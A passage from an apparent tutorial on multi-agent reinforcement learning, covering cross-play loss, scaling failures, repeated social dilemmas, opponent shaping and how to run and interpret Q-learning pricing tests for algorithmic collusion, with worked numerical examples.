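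Researchers have begun to test language-model agents on similar problems. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a two-player miniature of Hanabi with payoffs changed to be symmetric, which creates a choice between equally good conventions, much like the one between the nine levers. It also uses a harder version of the full game, with one life instead of three and only three hint tokens.

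### Measuring the loss with new partners

Agents can also overfit to their training partners without an arbitrary convention, as in the adding game. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a measure of this overfitting called *joint policy correlation*.

The measure starts with several training runs that differ only in their random seeds. Each run produces a player 1 and a player 2. The engineer then pairs every player 1 with every player 2 and records the average score of each pair in a table. Five runs give 5 pairs that trained together and 20 that did not. If $\bar{D}$ is the mean score of the pairs that trained together and $\bar{O}$ is the mean of the others, the proportional loss is

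$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

A fall from 30 to 20 gives a loss of 0.33. For agents that pick among the nine equal levers, the loss is about 0.89.

Lanctot and colleagues measured this loss for independent learners in three kinds of grid game. In laser tag, agents with a limited view earn a point each time they tag the other player. In gathering, they collect apples, and in pathfind, both earn a point when both have reached their destinations. The losses here are calculated from scores that add the two players' points. For the medium laser tag map, they differ from the losses printed in the paper (62.5% and 8.2%).

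| Game | Independent: same run | Independent: other runs | Loss | Varied training: same run | Varied training: other runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 139.7 | 138.7 | 0.7% |
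| Pathfind | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | 90.2 | 91.5 | None |

The right-hand half of the table shows their remedy. They keep a collection of policies for each player, much like MADDPG's ensembles, and train each new policy against a mixture of the other player's policies. On the large laser tag map, this nearly tripled the score with new partners. In pathfind, where independent learners had almost no problem, the same training lowered the score with new partners from 106.3 to 91.5, so it makes sense to measure the loss before applying a remedy.

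The ratio works only for positive scores. If a team's average falls from −10 to −20, the formula gives −1, which looks like an improvement. The plain difference between the averages is safer for tasks with penalties.

The full table is also more informative than its average. Suppose ten pairs of robots learn the corridor game, and five pairs adopt each of the two conventions. In 40 of the 90 new pairings, the robots will pass smoothly, and in the other 50 they will collide every time. The table would show two groups that work perfectly among themselves and fail with each other, while the average score of about −0.11 could suggest that all the pairs are mediocre.

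A small drop in score when agents from different runs are paired doesn't prove that a team has learned to play well. In the penalty game, relative overgeneralisation leads agents to the same safe actions in every run, so the new pairs earn 0, just as the original pairs did. Finding this failure requires comparing the team with an outside standard, such as a scripted team or a single controller that chooses both actions.

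### Teams that fail at a larger size

Coordination that works on a small map can break down on a larger one or with more agents. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learning agents to reach a single goal on square grids from 8×8 to 32×32, with between about 3% and 50% as many agents as cells. There were 19 combinations of grid size and agent count, with 50 training runs for each. A trial counted as a success only if every agent reached the goal.

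Success was common on small, sparse grids. It fell sharply towards zero as the grid became more crowded, and at a given density it also fell as the grid grew. With 16 agents on a 16×16 grid, arrival times quickly drew together and coordination improved smoothly. With 18 agents on a 24×24 grid, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered during training. The two cases have almost the same number of agents, so the difference is probably due mostly to the larger grid.

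Yamaguchi compares the pattern to a phase transition, such as water freezing, with a coordinated phase, a fragile zone and a jammed or disordered phase. The evidence for distinct phases is weaker than the evidence that success falls, because the analysis sets its thresholds at the 60th percentile of the study's own results. Those thresholds would divide the combinations into higher and lower groups whatever the data looked like.

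Counting a trial as a success only when every agent reaches the goal also exaggerates the drop. At the lowest density, an 8×8 grid has 2 agents and a 32×32 grid has 32. If each agent independently had a 95% chance of reaching the goal, the whole team would succeed 90% of the time on the small grid and only 19% on the large one. A team's success rate can therefore fall sharply even if its agents are as competent as before.

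Yamaguchi attributes the breakdown to non-stationarity, partly because the coordinated phase disappeared when the agents no longer received identity numbers as input. Yamaguchi argues that identical agents don't disturb each other's learning, but if they all change their policy at once, each one's environment still changes. The agents also shared one network and one replay buffer, so they weren't strictly independent learners.

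Despite these problems, the study is a good reason to test a team at the size it will have in use. Varying the number of agents and the size of the map separately helps show which one causes a failure. The results should include the share of agents that succeed as well as the share of teams. Testing several versions from late in training is better than testing one, because a team in the fragile zone may look excellent at one point and useless soon after. The rematching test is also worth repeating at each size, since in laser tag the loss with new partners doubled from the smallest map to the largest.

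## What selfish learners settle on when they meet repeatedly

Agents with separate rewards can fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit all of them. Suppose two fishers share a lake, and each day each of them takes a small catch or a large one. Small catches let the fish recover, but a large catch earns more on the day. The table shows one fisher's payoff:

| | Other takes a small catch | Other takes a large catch |
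|---|---|---|
| **Small catch** | 3 | 0 |
| **Large catch** | 5 | 1 |

A large catch earns more whatever the other fisher does. In a single round, both fishers therefore take a large catch and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had taken a small one. A game with this pattern is called a *prisoner's dilemma*. By convention, taking the small catch is called "cooperating" and taking the large one is called "defecting". Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round.

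### How a threat sustains cooperation

If the fishers meet every day, each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose both follow a *trigger strategy*, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, which earlier sections wrote as $\gamma$. Permanent cooperation is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. A fisher who defects earns 5 today and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

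$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

At $\delta = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At $\delta = 0.3$, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting 5.4, so the threat doesn't deter defection. The threat is credible because once both fishers defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This is a milder threat, so it works only if players are more patient. A fisher who defects once against it and then cooperates again earns 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Tit-for-tat therefore deters defection only if $3 + 3\delta \ge 5$, or $\delta \ge 2/3$. Both strategies can work with a memory of just one round.

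According to the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient agents can sustain any average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each agent gets more than the others could force it down to. In the fishing game, that minimum is 1. For example, both fishers could cooperate on odd days and only the second on even days. The first would average 4 and the second 1.5, which is still better for the second than permanent defection. Permanent defection is an equilibrium too, so the theorem doesn't predict what learning agents will do.

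### Why ordinary learners often defect

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could respond to the previous round, so they could have learned tit-for-tat. But when each agent followed the gradient of its own return from a random start, the pairs usually learned to defect.

The likely reason is that untrained partners don't reciprocate. In the fishing game, let $p$ be the probability that the partner cooperates after the agent has cooperated, and $q$ the probability that it cooperates after the agent has defected. In the long run, always cooperating earns $3p$ per round and always defecting earns $1 + 4q$. If the partner ignores the agent's behaviour and cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 3. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating earns 3 and defecting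 earns 1. Cooperating earns more only once the partner reciprocates, so neither agent has a reason to start cooperating.

Real conflicts also involve many small actions rather than a single choice between cooperating and defecting. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) classify an entire policy as cooperative or defecting by how it behaves, then check whether the average payoffs of such policies form a *social dilemma*. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other. Agents must also be tempted to defect, either by greed, because exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, or by fear of being exploited. The fishing game has both temptations.

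They tested this in Gathering, the apple-collecting game from the earlier rematching experiments. Each apple earns 1 point, and apples grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam that removes a rival for a while after two hits. The beam earns no points, so its only direct benefit is to leave more apples for the shooter. Two independent deep Q-learners trained for 40 million steps in versions of the game with different delays.

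Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. This makes sense because one agent can't pick every apple when they are plentiful, so it gains little from removing its rival. The results don't show that the agents learned to retaliate, since an agent can fire at the same rate whether it is clearing the field or punishing its rival.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a single prey, and both receive a reward if they are close together when it is caught. Agents cooperated more when the reward for a joint capture was larger. The average payoffs in both games formed a prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues found that the same change in conditions could still encourage cooperation in one game and discourage it in the other, so a payoff table alone doesn't reliably predict what agents will learn.

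### Learning to influence another learner

An ordinary learner treats its partner as fixed during each update. Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, instead optimises an agent's return after the partner's next learning step. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the agents' policy parameters and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns, agent 1 updates

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha\left[\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\right]$$

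Here $\alpha$ is agent 1's learning rate and $\eta$ is the learning rate it assumes for agent 2. The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second term combines how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy with how agent 1 can affect the direction of that change. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

For example, suppose helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other agent 3. Agent 2 gives $y$ units of help, and agent 1 returns $x$ units for each unit it receives:

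$$V_1 = 3y - xy, \qquad V_2 = 3xy - y$$

Suppose $x = 0.2$ and $y = 0.5$. Agent 1's ordinary gradient is $-y = -0.5$, so it would return fewer favours. Agent 2's gradient is $3x - 1 = -0.4$, so it would help less. With $\eta = 0.1$, LOLA adds $0.1 \times (3 - 0.2) \times 3 = 0.84$ to agent 1's gradient, bringing it to $+0.34$, so agent 1 returns more favours. Once $x$ is above one third, agent 2 gains by helping more.

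In the version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, ordinary learners earned about −2 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. LOLA also had the highest average return in a tournament against several other learning methods, and an agent gained by switching to it from ordinary learning. Owners who care only about their own profit would therefore have a reason to adopt it.

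But in its exact form, LOLA requires the partner's policy parameters and the gradient of the partner's return. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that infers the partner's policy from its actions, and agents using it learned to cooperate in a grid game. This version still uses the partner's rewards, which rival firms would have to estimate.

Another weakness of LOLA is that each agent models its partner as an ordinary learner, even when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA can also move agents away from stable solutions they have already reached. COLA makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, while another successor, SOS, combines LOLA with a more stable method. *LOQA* (2024) applies opponent shaping to partners that use Q-learning.

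### When competition is unstable

LOLA agents reach reciprocity because their updates are designed to influence a partner. Ordinary learners can also reach it under some conditions, which *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) works out for actor-critic agents. Its main application is a *Cournot game*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

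Suppose two firms produce $q_1$ and $q_2$ at no cost, and the price is $12 - q_1 - q_2$. At the one-round Nash equilibrium, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If each produces only 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. A firm that cheats can produce 4.5 and earn 20.25 once. A threat to return permanently to the Nash equilibrium therefore sustains the lower output when the discount factor $\delta$ is at least $(20.25 - 18)/(20.25 - 16) \approx 0.53$.

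Possnig shows that the agents' policies eventually follow a simple differential equation,

$$\dot\rho = B(\rho) - \rho$$

where $\rho$ contains all the agents' policies and $B(\rho)$ their best responses. Every equilibrium is a resting point of this equation, but exploration keeps pushing the policies slightly away from it. If an equilibrium is stable, the policies move back after a small push, and the agents have a positive probability of learning it. If it is unstable, they never settle there.

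Without memory, the Nash equilibrium in the example is stable. If one firm produces 4.4 instead of the equilibrium quantity of 4, the other's best response is 3.8, which is only half as far from equilibrium, in the opposite direction. Under standard conditions on demand and costs, Possnig's agents then converge to the Nash equilibrium with certainty. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* (2020) proves that policy-gradient learners converge fast under its own conditions. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) shows that Q-learners without memory also spend almost all their time at the Nash equilibrium in the long run, if they explore rarely but never stop. Collusive outcomes in simulations of such agents are therefore a sign that the agents have not learned enough.

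Memory can change this result, depending on what the agents remember. Possnig considers agents that share a signal with two values. If the signal records only whether the last price was high or low relative to a fixed cutoff, the Nash equilibrium remains stable. If a low price instead switches the signal to its other value and a high price leaves it unchanged, the Nash equilibrium can become unstable.

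To see why, suppose the rival happens to produce slightly less in state A and slightly more in state B. State A is now more profitable. In A, a low price would end the good state, so the firm also produces less to keep the price up. In B, a low price would bring the good state back, so the firm produces more to push the price down. Its response reinforces the original difference between the states.

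The Nash equilibrium is unstable exactly when this feedback is strong enough:

$$\left|\, b + \delta\,\frac{P'_{AB} + P'_{BA}}{\omega}\cdot\frac{u_2}{u_{11}} \,\right| > 1$$

Here $b$ is the slope of the one-round best response, −0.5 in the example. $P'_{AB}$ and $P'_{BA}$ measure how much extra output raises the chance of moving from A to B and from B to A. The remaining terms are the effect of the rival's output on profit ($u_2$), the curvature of profit in the firm's own output ($u_{11}$), and a positive scaling factor ($\omega$). When the signal only records the last price, the two probabilities change by opposite amounts and the second term is zero. Suppose the second term is 1.8 with the switching signal, so the total is 1.3. If both probabilities respond equally, a difference of 0.10 in each state grows to 0.13 and then to about 0.17.

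Possnig proves that, for a wide class of markets with noisy prices and patient firms, some switching signal both makes the Nash equilibrium unstable and supports a collusive equilibrium. The collusive equilibrium is a reward-punishment scheme in which firms produce less than the Nash quantity in state A and more in state B. If a further stability condition holds, agents have a positive probability of learning the collusive equilibrium.

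The positive probability could be very small, and the agents might cycle forever instead of settling. The proofs also assume that each agent's value estimates become accurate faster than the policies change, and that all agents observe the same signal. A designer probably wouldn't supply such a switching signal deliberately. A network with memory might develop something similar, but Possnig's theorems don't show that it would.

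### A folk theorem for learners

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a broader result for agents that remember a finite number of rounds. If the agents are patient enough and remember enough rounds, they can sustain approximately any payoffs that the game can produce and that give each agent more than its guaranteed minimum. They can do this in a *strict* equilibrium, where any agent that alone changes its strategy becomes worse off. Q-learners that start close enough to the Q-values of such an equilibrium, with a small enough learning rate, will keep playing it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Gradient learners that start nearby converge to equivalent behaviour.

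So ordinary learning can preserve collusion without communication, but the theorems don't cover how agents first get close to a collusive equilibrium. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave open how large the neighbourhoods around these equilibria are, and that size largely determines how likely collusion is from an arbitrary start. If firms train their agents in a simulator before using them, the agents might start close enough, depending on the simulator.

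Their conclusion that collusion is "an inherent feature" of multi-agent reinforcement learning is therefore too strong. Permanent defection in the fishing game is also a strict equilibrium, so by the same argument, agents that start near it will keep defecting. The main theorems also assume that agents observe each other's past actions perfectly. When observations are private or noisy, the theorems cover only some kinds of equilibrium.

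Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study which equilibrium agents end up in under one learning rule. Each agent holds a belief about the others' policies and plays close to a best response to it. From time to time, the agent tests this belief against what it has observed and replaces it if the test fails. If the belief passes, the agent still sometimes tries a new one, but less often when it expects a high return. In the simplest version, it does this with probability $\xi^V$, where $\xi$ is a small number and $V$ is the agent's expected return.

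Let $V$ be the average payoff in the fishing game and $\xi = 0.01$. Under mutual defection, each fisher tries a new belief after 1% of passed tests. Under the lopsided arrangement, the poorer fisher does so after 0.1% of them. Under mutual cooperation, the probability is one in a million, so cooperation lasts longest. Wang and Wu prove that as $\xi$ approaches zero, agents spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the return of the worst-off agent.

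In a repeated Cournot game, every long-run outcome is therefore collusive if the firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe output accurately enough. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. A longer memory never lowers the worst-off firm's expected return, apart from small errors in beliefs. An agent's owner can also influence the outcome through the learning rule, much as in opponent shaping. An agent that is harder to satisfy abandons equilibria more readily, which favours equilibria in which it earns more.

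Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, but their rule makes dissatisfied agents explore more, while an ordinary Q-learner's exploration rate doesn't depend on its profit. Their result also describes a limit in which exploration almost disappears, and agents may take an extremely long time to approach it. Pricing experiments with standard algorithms are needed to see what happens within a realistic period.

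### Fishers and sellers

Foerster and colleagues warn that learning agents without reciprocity would lead to "disastrous outcomes". For the two fishers this concern is reasonable, because cooperation raises both their incomes and protects the lake. But the same payoff table could describe two sellers, with a high price replacing the small catch and a low price replacing the large one. Tit-for-tat would then keep prices high, so a training method that reliably produced reciprocity would also reliably produce collusion between the sellers.

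Foerster and colleagues measure social welfare by adding up the agents' rewards, which leaves out anyone who isn't an agent. In the Cournot example, the firms together earn 32 at the Nash equilibrium and 36 if they collude to restrict output. The buyers' benefit, which is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, falls from 32 to 18. Collusion therefore counts as an improvement of 4 on this measure, even though the buyers lose 14.

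## Running a pricing test for collusion

The theorems in the previous section describe the outcomes that learning agents can settle on, but not how often standard agents settle on them. To find out, economists let pricing agents compete in a simulated market whose competitive and monopoly prices can be calculated exactly. Most of these studies use the market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) or a close variant.

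An important earlier study, *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008), found that Q-learners produced less than the Nash quantity, which kept prices high. But Calvano and colleagues point out that output fell even further when the agents had no memory or ignored the future, which suggests that the high prices came from poor learning rather than threats of retaliation.

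### The market and its benchmarks

Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment in every round. Firm $i$'s share of all potential buyers is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and its profit is $(p_i - c)\,q_i$. The quality of both products is $a = 2$ and the cost per unit is $c = 1$. The parameter $\mu = 0.25$ measures how different the products seem to buyers, and $a_0 = 0$ is the appeal of buying nothing. Buyers need that last option because, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) notes, without it total demand would never fall and the best collusive price would be infinite.

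At the Nash price, neither firm gains by changing its own price. At the monopoly price, the two firms' joint profit is highest. Setting the slope of profit to zero in each case gives

$$p^N - c = \frac{\mu}{1-q} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p^M - c = \frac{\mu}{1-2q}$$

where $q$ is each firm's share at that price. The solutions are $p^N \approx 1.473$, with a profit of 0.223 per firm, and $p^M \approx 1.925$, with a profit of 0.337. The share of buyers who go without rises from 6% to 27%.

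Against a rival that charges the monopoly price, the best one-round undercut is a price of about 1.66, which earns 0.412. By the same calculation as for the two fishers, the threat of a permanent return to the Nash price deters this if

$$\delta \ge \frac{0.4117 - 0.3375}{0.4117 - 0.2229} \approx 0.39$$

The *price index* measures how far the average price has moved from the Nash price towards the monopoly price, and the *profit index* does the same for profits. They can differ a lot for the same behaviour:

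| Price charged by both firms | Profit per firm | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.505 | 0.236 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1.583 | 0.266 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 1.699 (halfway) | 0.304 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

Profit hardly changes near the monopoly price, so most of the gain from collusion comes from the first part of the price rise. Calvano and colleagues report an average profit index of 0.85. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports an average price index of 0.67 from a replication with 1,024 pairs of agents. The table shows that the two results are nearly the same, even though the second figure looks much lower.

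### Training the agents

Each firm has its own Q-learning agent, which remembers only the last round's two prices. The experiment runs as follows.

1. Choose 15 equally spaced prices that extend a tenth of the Nash–monopoly gap beyond each end. They run from about 1.43 to 1.97 in steps of 0.039.
2. Give each agent a table with a row for each of the $15 \times 15 = 225$ possible pairs of last prices and a column for each of the 15 prices it can charge, 3,375 cells in all.
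3. Fill each column with the average profit of that price against a rival that prices at random, divided by $1-\delta$. Draw the first pair of last prices at random.
4. In round $t$, let each agent pick a random price with probability $\epsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$, and otherwise the price with the highest value in the current row. If several prices tie, it takes the lowest.
5. Update the one cell that each agent used, with a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.15$ and a discount factor of $\delta = 0.95$.
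6. Stop when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 rows for 100,000 rounds, or after a billion rounds.
7. Turn exploration off and record the prices and profits. If the prices cycle, average over a full cycle.

Calvano and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 sessions with each group of settings.

As an example of step 5, suppose both agents charge 1.776 in the first round. The cell for that price starts at 5.59. The profit is 0.322 and the best value in the next row is 6.28, so the target is $0.322 + 0.95 \times 6.28 = 6.29$. The cell moves 15% of the way there, to 5.70.

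The main experiment uses $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$. Agents then choose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million. (For $\beta = 10^{-5}$, the paper gives 14% after 100,000 rounds, but its formula gives 37%.)

This is less exploration than it seems. Each agent makes about 250,000 random choices in total, but only about a third of them follow a round in which both agents also chose at random. Excluding random choices that happen to match the preferred price, an agent visits each cell purely by chance about 20 times. After 20 updates, the starting value still has a weight of $0.85^{20} \approx 4\%$.

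### What Calvano and colleagues found

Nearly all sessions converged, typically after several hundred thousand rounds or more. The profit index averaged 0.85 across sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.11. In about half of the sessions, each agent's behaviour was a best response to the other's in the situations they reached.

Both firms charged the same constant price in only 28% of the sessions. In 37%, their prices were constant but unequal. In 24%, the firms alternated between two pairs of prices, and in the rest they followed longer cycles.

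The result held across a wide range of settings. Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 exploration schedules, and the average profit index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. It was highest when agents explored a lot and learned slowly, but too much exploration or too slow a learning rate lowered it.

The index fell as the number of firms increased. The table adds the benchmarks for each number of firms and the average number of chance visits to each cell, both calculated as above.

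| Firms | Nash price | Monopoly price | Cells per agent | Chance visits per cell | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 3,375 | 20 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 50,625 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 759,375 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

The agents' training probably explains part of this fall. Calvano and colleagues kept the exploration schedule fixed while the tables grew, so agents with two or three rivals had far less experience per cell. When they gave three firms more exploration and a lower learning rate, the index rose to about 0.75.

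Lowering the discount factor also reduced profits, as theory predicts. At $\delta = 0.35$, just below the level at which permanent retaliation could protect the monopoly price, the profit index was 0.16. The index rose slightly at even lower values, which theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of the learning rule, since the weight of new profits in the table is roughly $\alpha(1-\delta)$. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.95 to 0.35 makes that weight 13 times as large, so it changes how the agents learn as well as how patient they are.

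Collusion weakened but persisted when the firms differed or market conditions changed. When one firm's costs were half the other's, the profit index was 0.76. With random swings in demand, it was 0.80 or 0.70, depending on the size of the swings. The profit index fell below 0.60 when a second firm entered and left the market at random.

These agents learn slowly. At one price change an hour, a million rounds would take about 114 years, and Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, argues that such time scales may make the simulations hard to apply to real markets. With a discount factor of $\delta = 0.95$, a profit 100 rounds away counts for only 0.6% as much as the same profit today, so for an agent maximizing discounted profit, anything learned after the first few hundred rounds would matter very little. *Artificial Collusion* similarly objects that Q-learning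 reaches collusive equilibria only on time scales irrelevant to the firm's objective. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where such agents end up than of what a firm would gain by training them in a live market.

### Firms that take turns

Real firms rarely change their prices at the same moment, so *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2021) has two Q-learners take turns, with each price fixed for two rounds. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, so the cheaper firm gets all the buyers and sells $1-p$ units at price $p$. The seven possible prices run from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. Each agent sees only its rival's current price, so its Q-table has just 49 cells. The best joint price is 0.5, which earns each firm 0.125 per round.

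The competitive benchmark is less obvious, because competition in this kind of market can produce a cycle in which the firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price again. With seven prices, the most competitive cycle runs through 4/6, 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. The firms' combined profits in these five rounds are 0, 0.25, 0.222, 0.139 and 0. The first is zero because the firm that returns to 4/6 sells nothing while its rival still charges 0. Each firm therefore earns an average of 0.061 per round, almost half the collusive profit. A researcher who used zero profit as the benchmark would mistake this cycle for substantial collusion.

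In 667 of 1,000 runs, the agents reached an equilibrium with profits above this benchmark, and 241 of those were at the best joint price. Klein counts all 667 as collusive. The benchmark is slightly too low, because two firms that always charge one step above cost earn 0.069 each, an outcome Klein elsewhere calls competitive. But most runs ended at or just below the maximum joint profit, so a stricter benchmark would probably not change the main finding.

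With 25 prices instead of seven, the agents almost never reached an equilibrium. They settled into cycles in which the same firm always made the costly jump back to a high price and the other took advantage of it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. When the discount factor was low, the agents consistently learned to compete.

### Mistakes that spoil the test

A test that stops early can find high prices before the agents have learned anything. Two agents that price at random from the 15-price grid score about 0.50 on both indices because the middle of the grid lies halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. When Calvano and colleagues plot profits during training, they correct for this by comparing the agents with hypothetical ones that explore equally often but otherwise charge the Nash price. Profits rose above this stricter benchmark well before the agents settled.

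Turning exploration off doesn't solve the problem if the agents are still poorly trained. The starting values in step 3 are highest for a price of 1.583, which is the best reply to a rival that prices at random. Two untrained agents that follow their tables would therefore both charge 1.583 and get a profit index of 0.38 without colluding.

Something like this may have happened when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tried finer price grids. They trained every pair for two million rounds, and the average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. On the two finest grids, almost every pair ended at the same price level. But an agent with 200 prices has eight million cells, so at least three quarters were never updated. The final price index was almost exactly what the best reply to random pricing would give, so these agents had probably learned little more than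 how to respond to a rival that explores. Calvano and colleagues, who trained until behaviour was stable, still found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices, even though they had not increased exploration either.

On the original grid, the shorter training made little difference. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with the full stopping rule, and the main results of their later tests held. Training for a fixed number of rounds is reasonable if a few longer runs produce the same results.

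On a coarse price grid, a small mistake can look like collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) includes a version of this market with only four prices, spaced at half the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. If both agents end up one step higher, the price index rises by 0.50.

Even with 15 prices, the grid doesn't contain the exact Nash price. The nearest prices on it are 1.466 and 1.505, and both are equilibria of the one-round game on this grid. If both firms charge 1.466, or both charge 1.505, neither can gain by switching to another price on the grid. The profit index is −0.02 at the lower price and 0.12 at the higher one, so a result of 0.10 is compatible with competition.

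Starting values can also create high prices. Suppose every cell starts at 10, more than the 6.75 that permanent monopoly pricing is worth. Trying any price will then lower its cell. If the profit is 0.223, the cell falls to 9.96, and the agent tries another price the next time it is in that row. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a later paper by Calvano's team, calls this optimistic initialisation and describes it as a form of non-random exploration. When Calvano and colleagues started the tables at a large constant and switched off random exploration, the agents reached almost the full monopoly profit.

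Starting values of zero also bias the agent toward the first price it tries in a given row. Any price above cost earns a profit in this market, so that first price immediately looks better than the 14 the agent hasn't tried. Without enough exploration, the agent will keep charging it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can become locked in from zero starting values and gives a lower bound on the probability that this happens.

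The standard starting values range from 4.1 to 6.3, which is optimistic compared with permanent competition at the Nash price, worth only 4.5. But when Calvano and colleagues started from each price's value against a rival that always charges the Nash price, the profit index stayed above 0.70. The main result therefore doesn't depend on optimistic starting values, though any new test is worth repeating with low ones.

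The benchmark prices need to be recalculated whenever the market changes. If three firms all charge 1.473, the Nash price for two firms, their price index is 0.16 against the three-firm benchmarks. A researcher who kept the two-firm benchmarks would get an index of 0 and report no collusion.

A control group of agents that can't sustain collusion reveals several of these mistakes. The simplest controls are agents without memory and agents that ignore the future. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, agents without memory earned only slightly more than the grid alone would explain. If the controls in a new test score 0.40, the other agents' high prices aren't yet evidence of collusion. If the controls score close to zero and the other agents score 0.85, memory and patience matter, but this doesn't show that the agents use them to punish undercutting.

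## Telling learned collusion from a failure to compete

Two pricing agents can settle on high prices either because they have learned that undercutting provokes retaliation, so neither gains by trying it, or because they have failed to discover that a lower price would earn them more. Calvano and colleagues defend the first explanation, and several later studies defend the second. To tell the two apart, economists usually freeze the agents' policies after training and then change one thing, such as one agent's price in a single round or the partner it is matched with.

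### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues let each pair of agents settle on prices, then forced one agent to undercut for a single round at the price that earned it the most in that round. Both agents then went back to following their learned policies. Economists call this an *impulse-response test*. The rival lowered its own price in response, and most pairs returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. If a pair had settled at 1.78, for example, the rival typically dropped to about 1.54. More than 95% of the undercuts reduced the undercutting agent's total discounted profit, usually by 3% to 4%.

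After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices even further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first, while agents carrying out a punishment would. They also found that harsher responses were correlated with higher profits (0.76) across the learning rates and exploration schedules they tested.

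Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of them. On average, the undercut gained 0.035 in the first round and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. It was unprofitable overall in 92% of pairs.

So the agents do respond to an undercut, and the response usually makes that undercut unprofitable. But the test covers only one kind of deviation, in which an agent cheats once and then goes back to its usual policy. A small example shows what this can miss. Two sellers face the payoffs of the fishing game: 3 each at the high price, 1 each at the low price, and 5 and 0 if one undercuts the other. The rival charges the low price after any round in which the seller undercuts it, and the high price otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.95, the seller's options are worth:

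| Seller's plan | Payoffs in rounds 1 to 7 | Total discounted payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always high | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 60.0 |
| Low once, then high | 5, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 59.2 |
| Low for five rounds, then high | 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 0, 3 | 59.5 |
| Always low | 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 | 61.0 |

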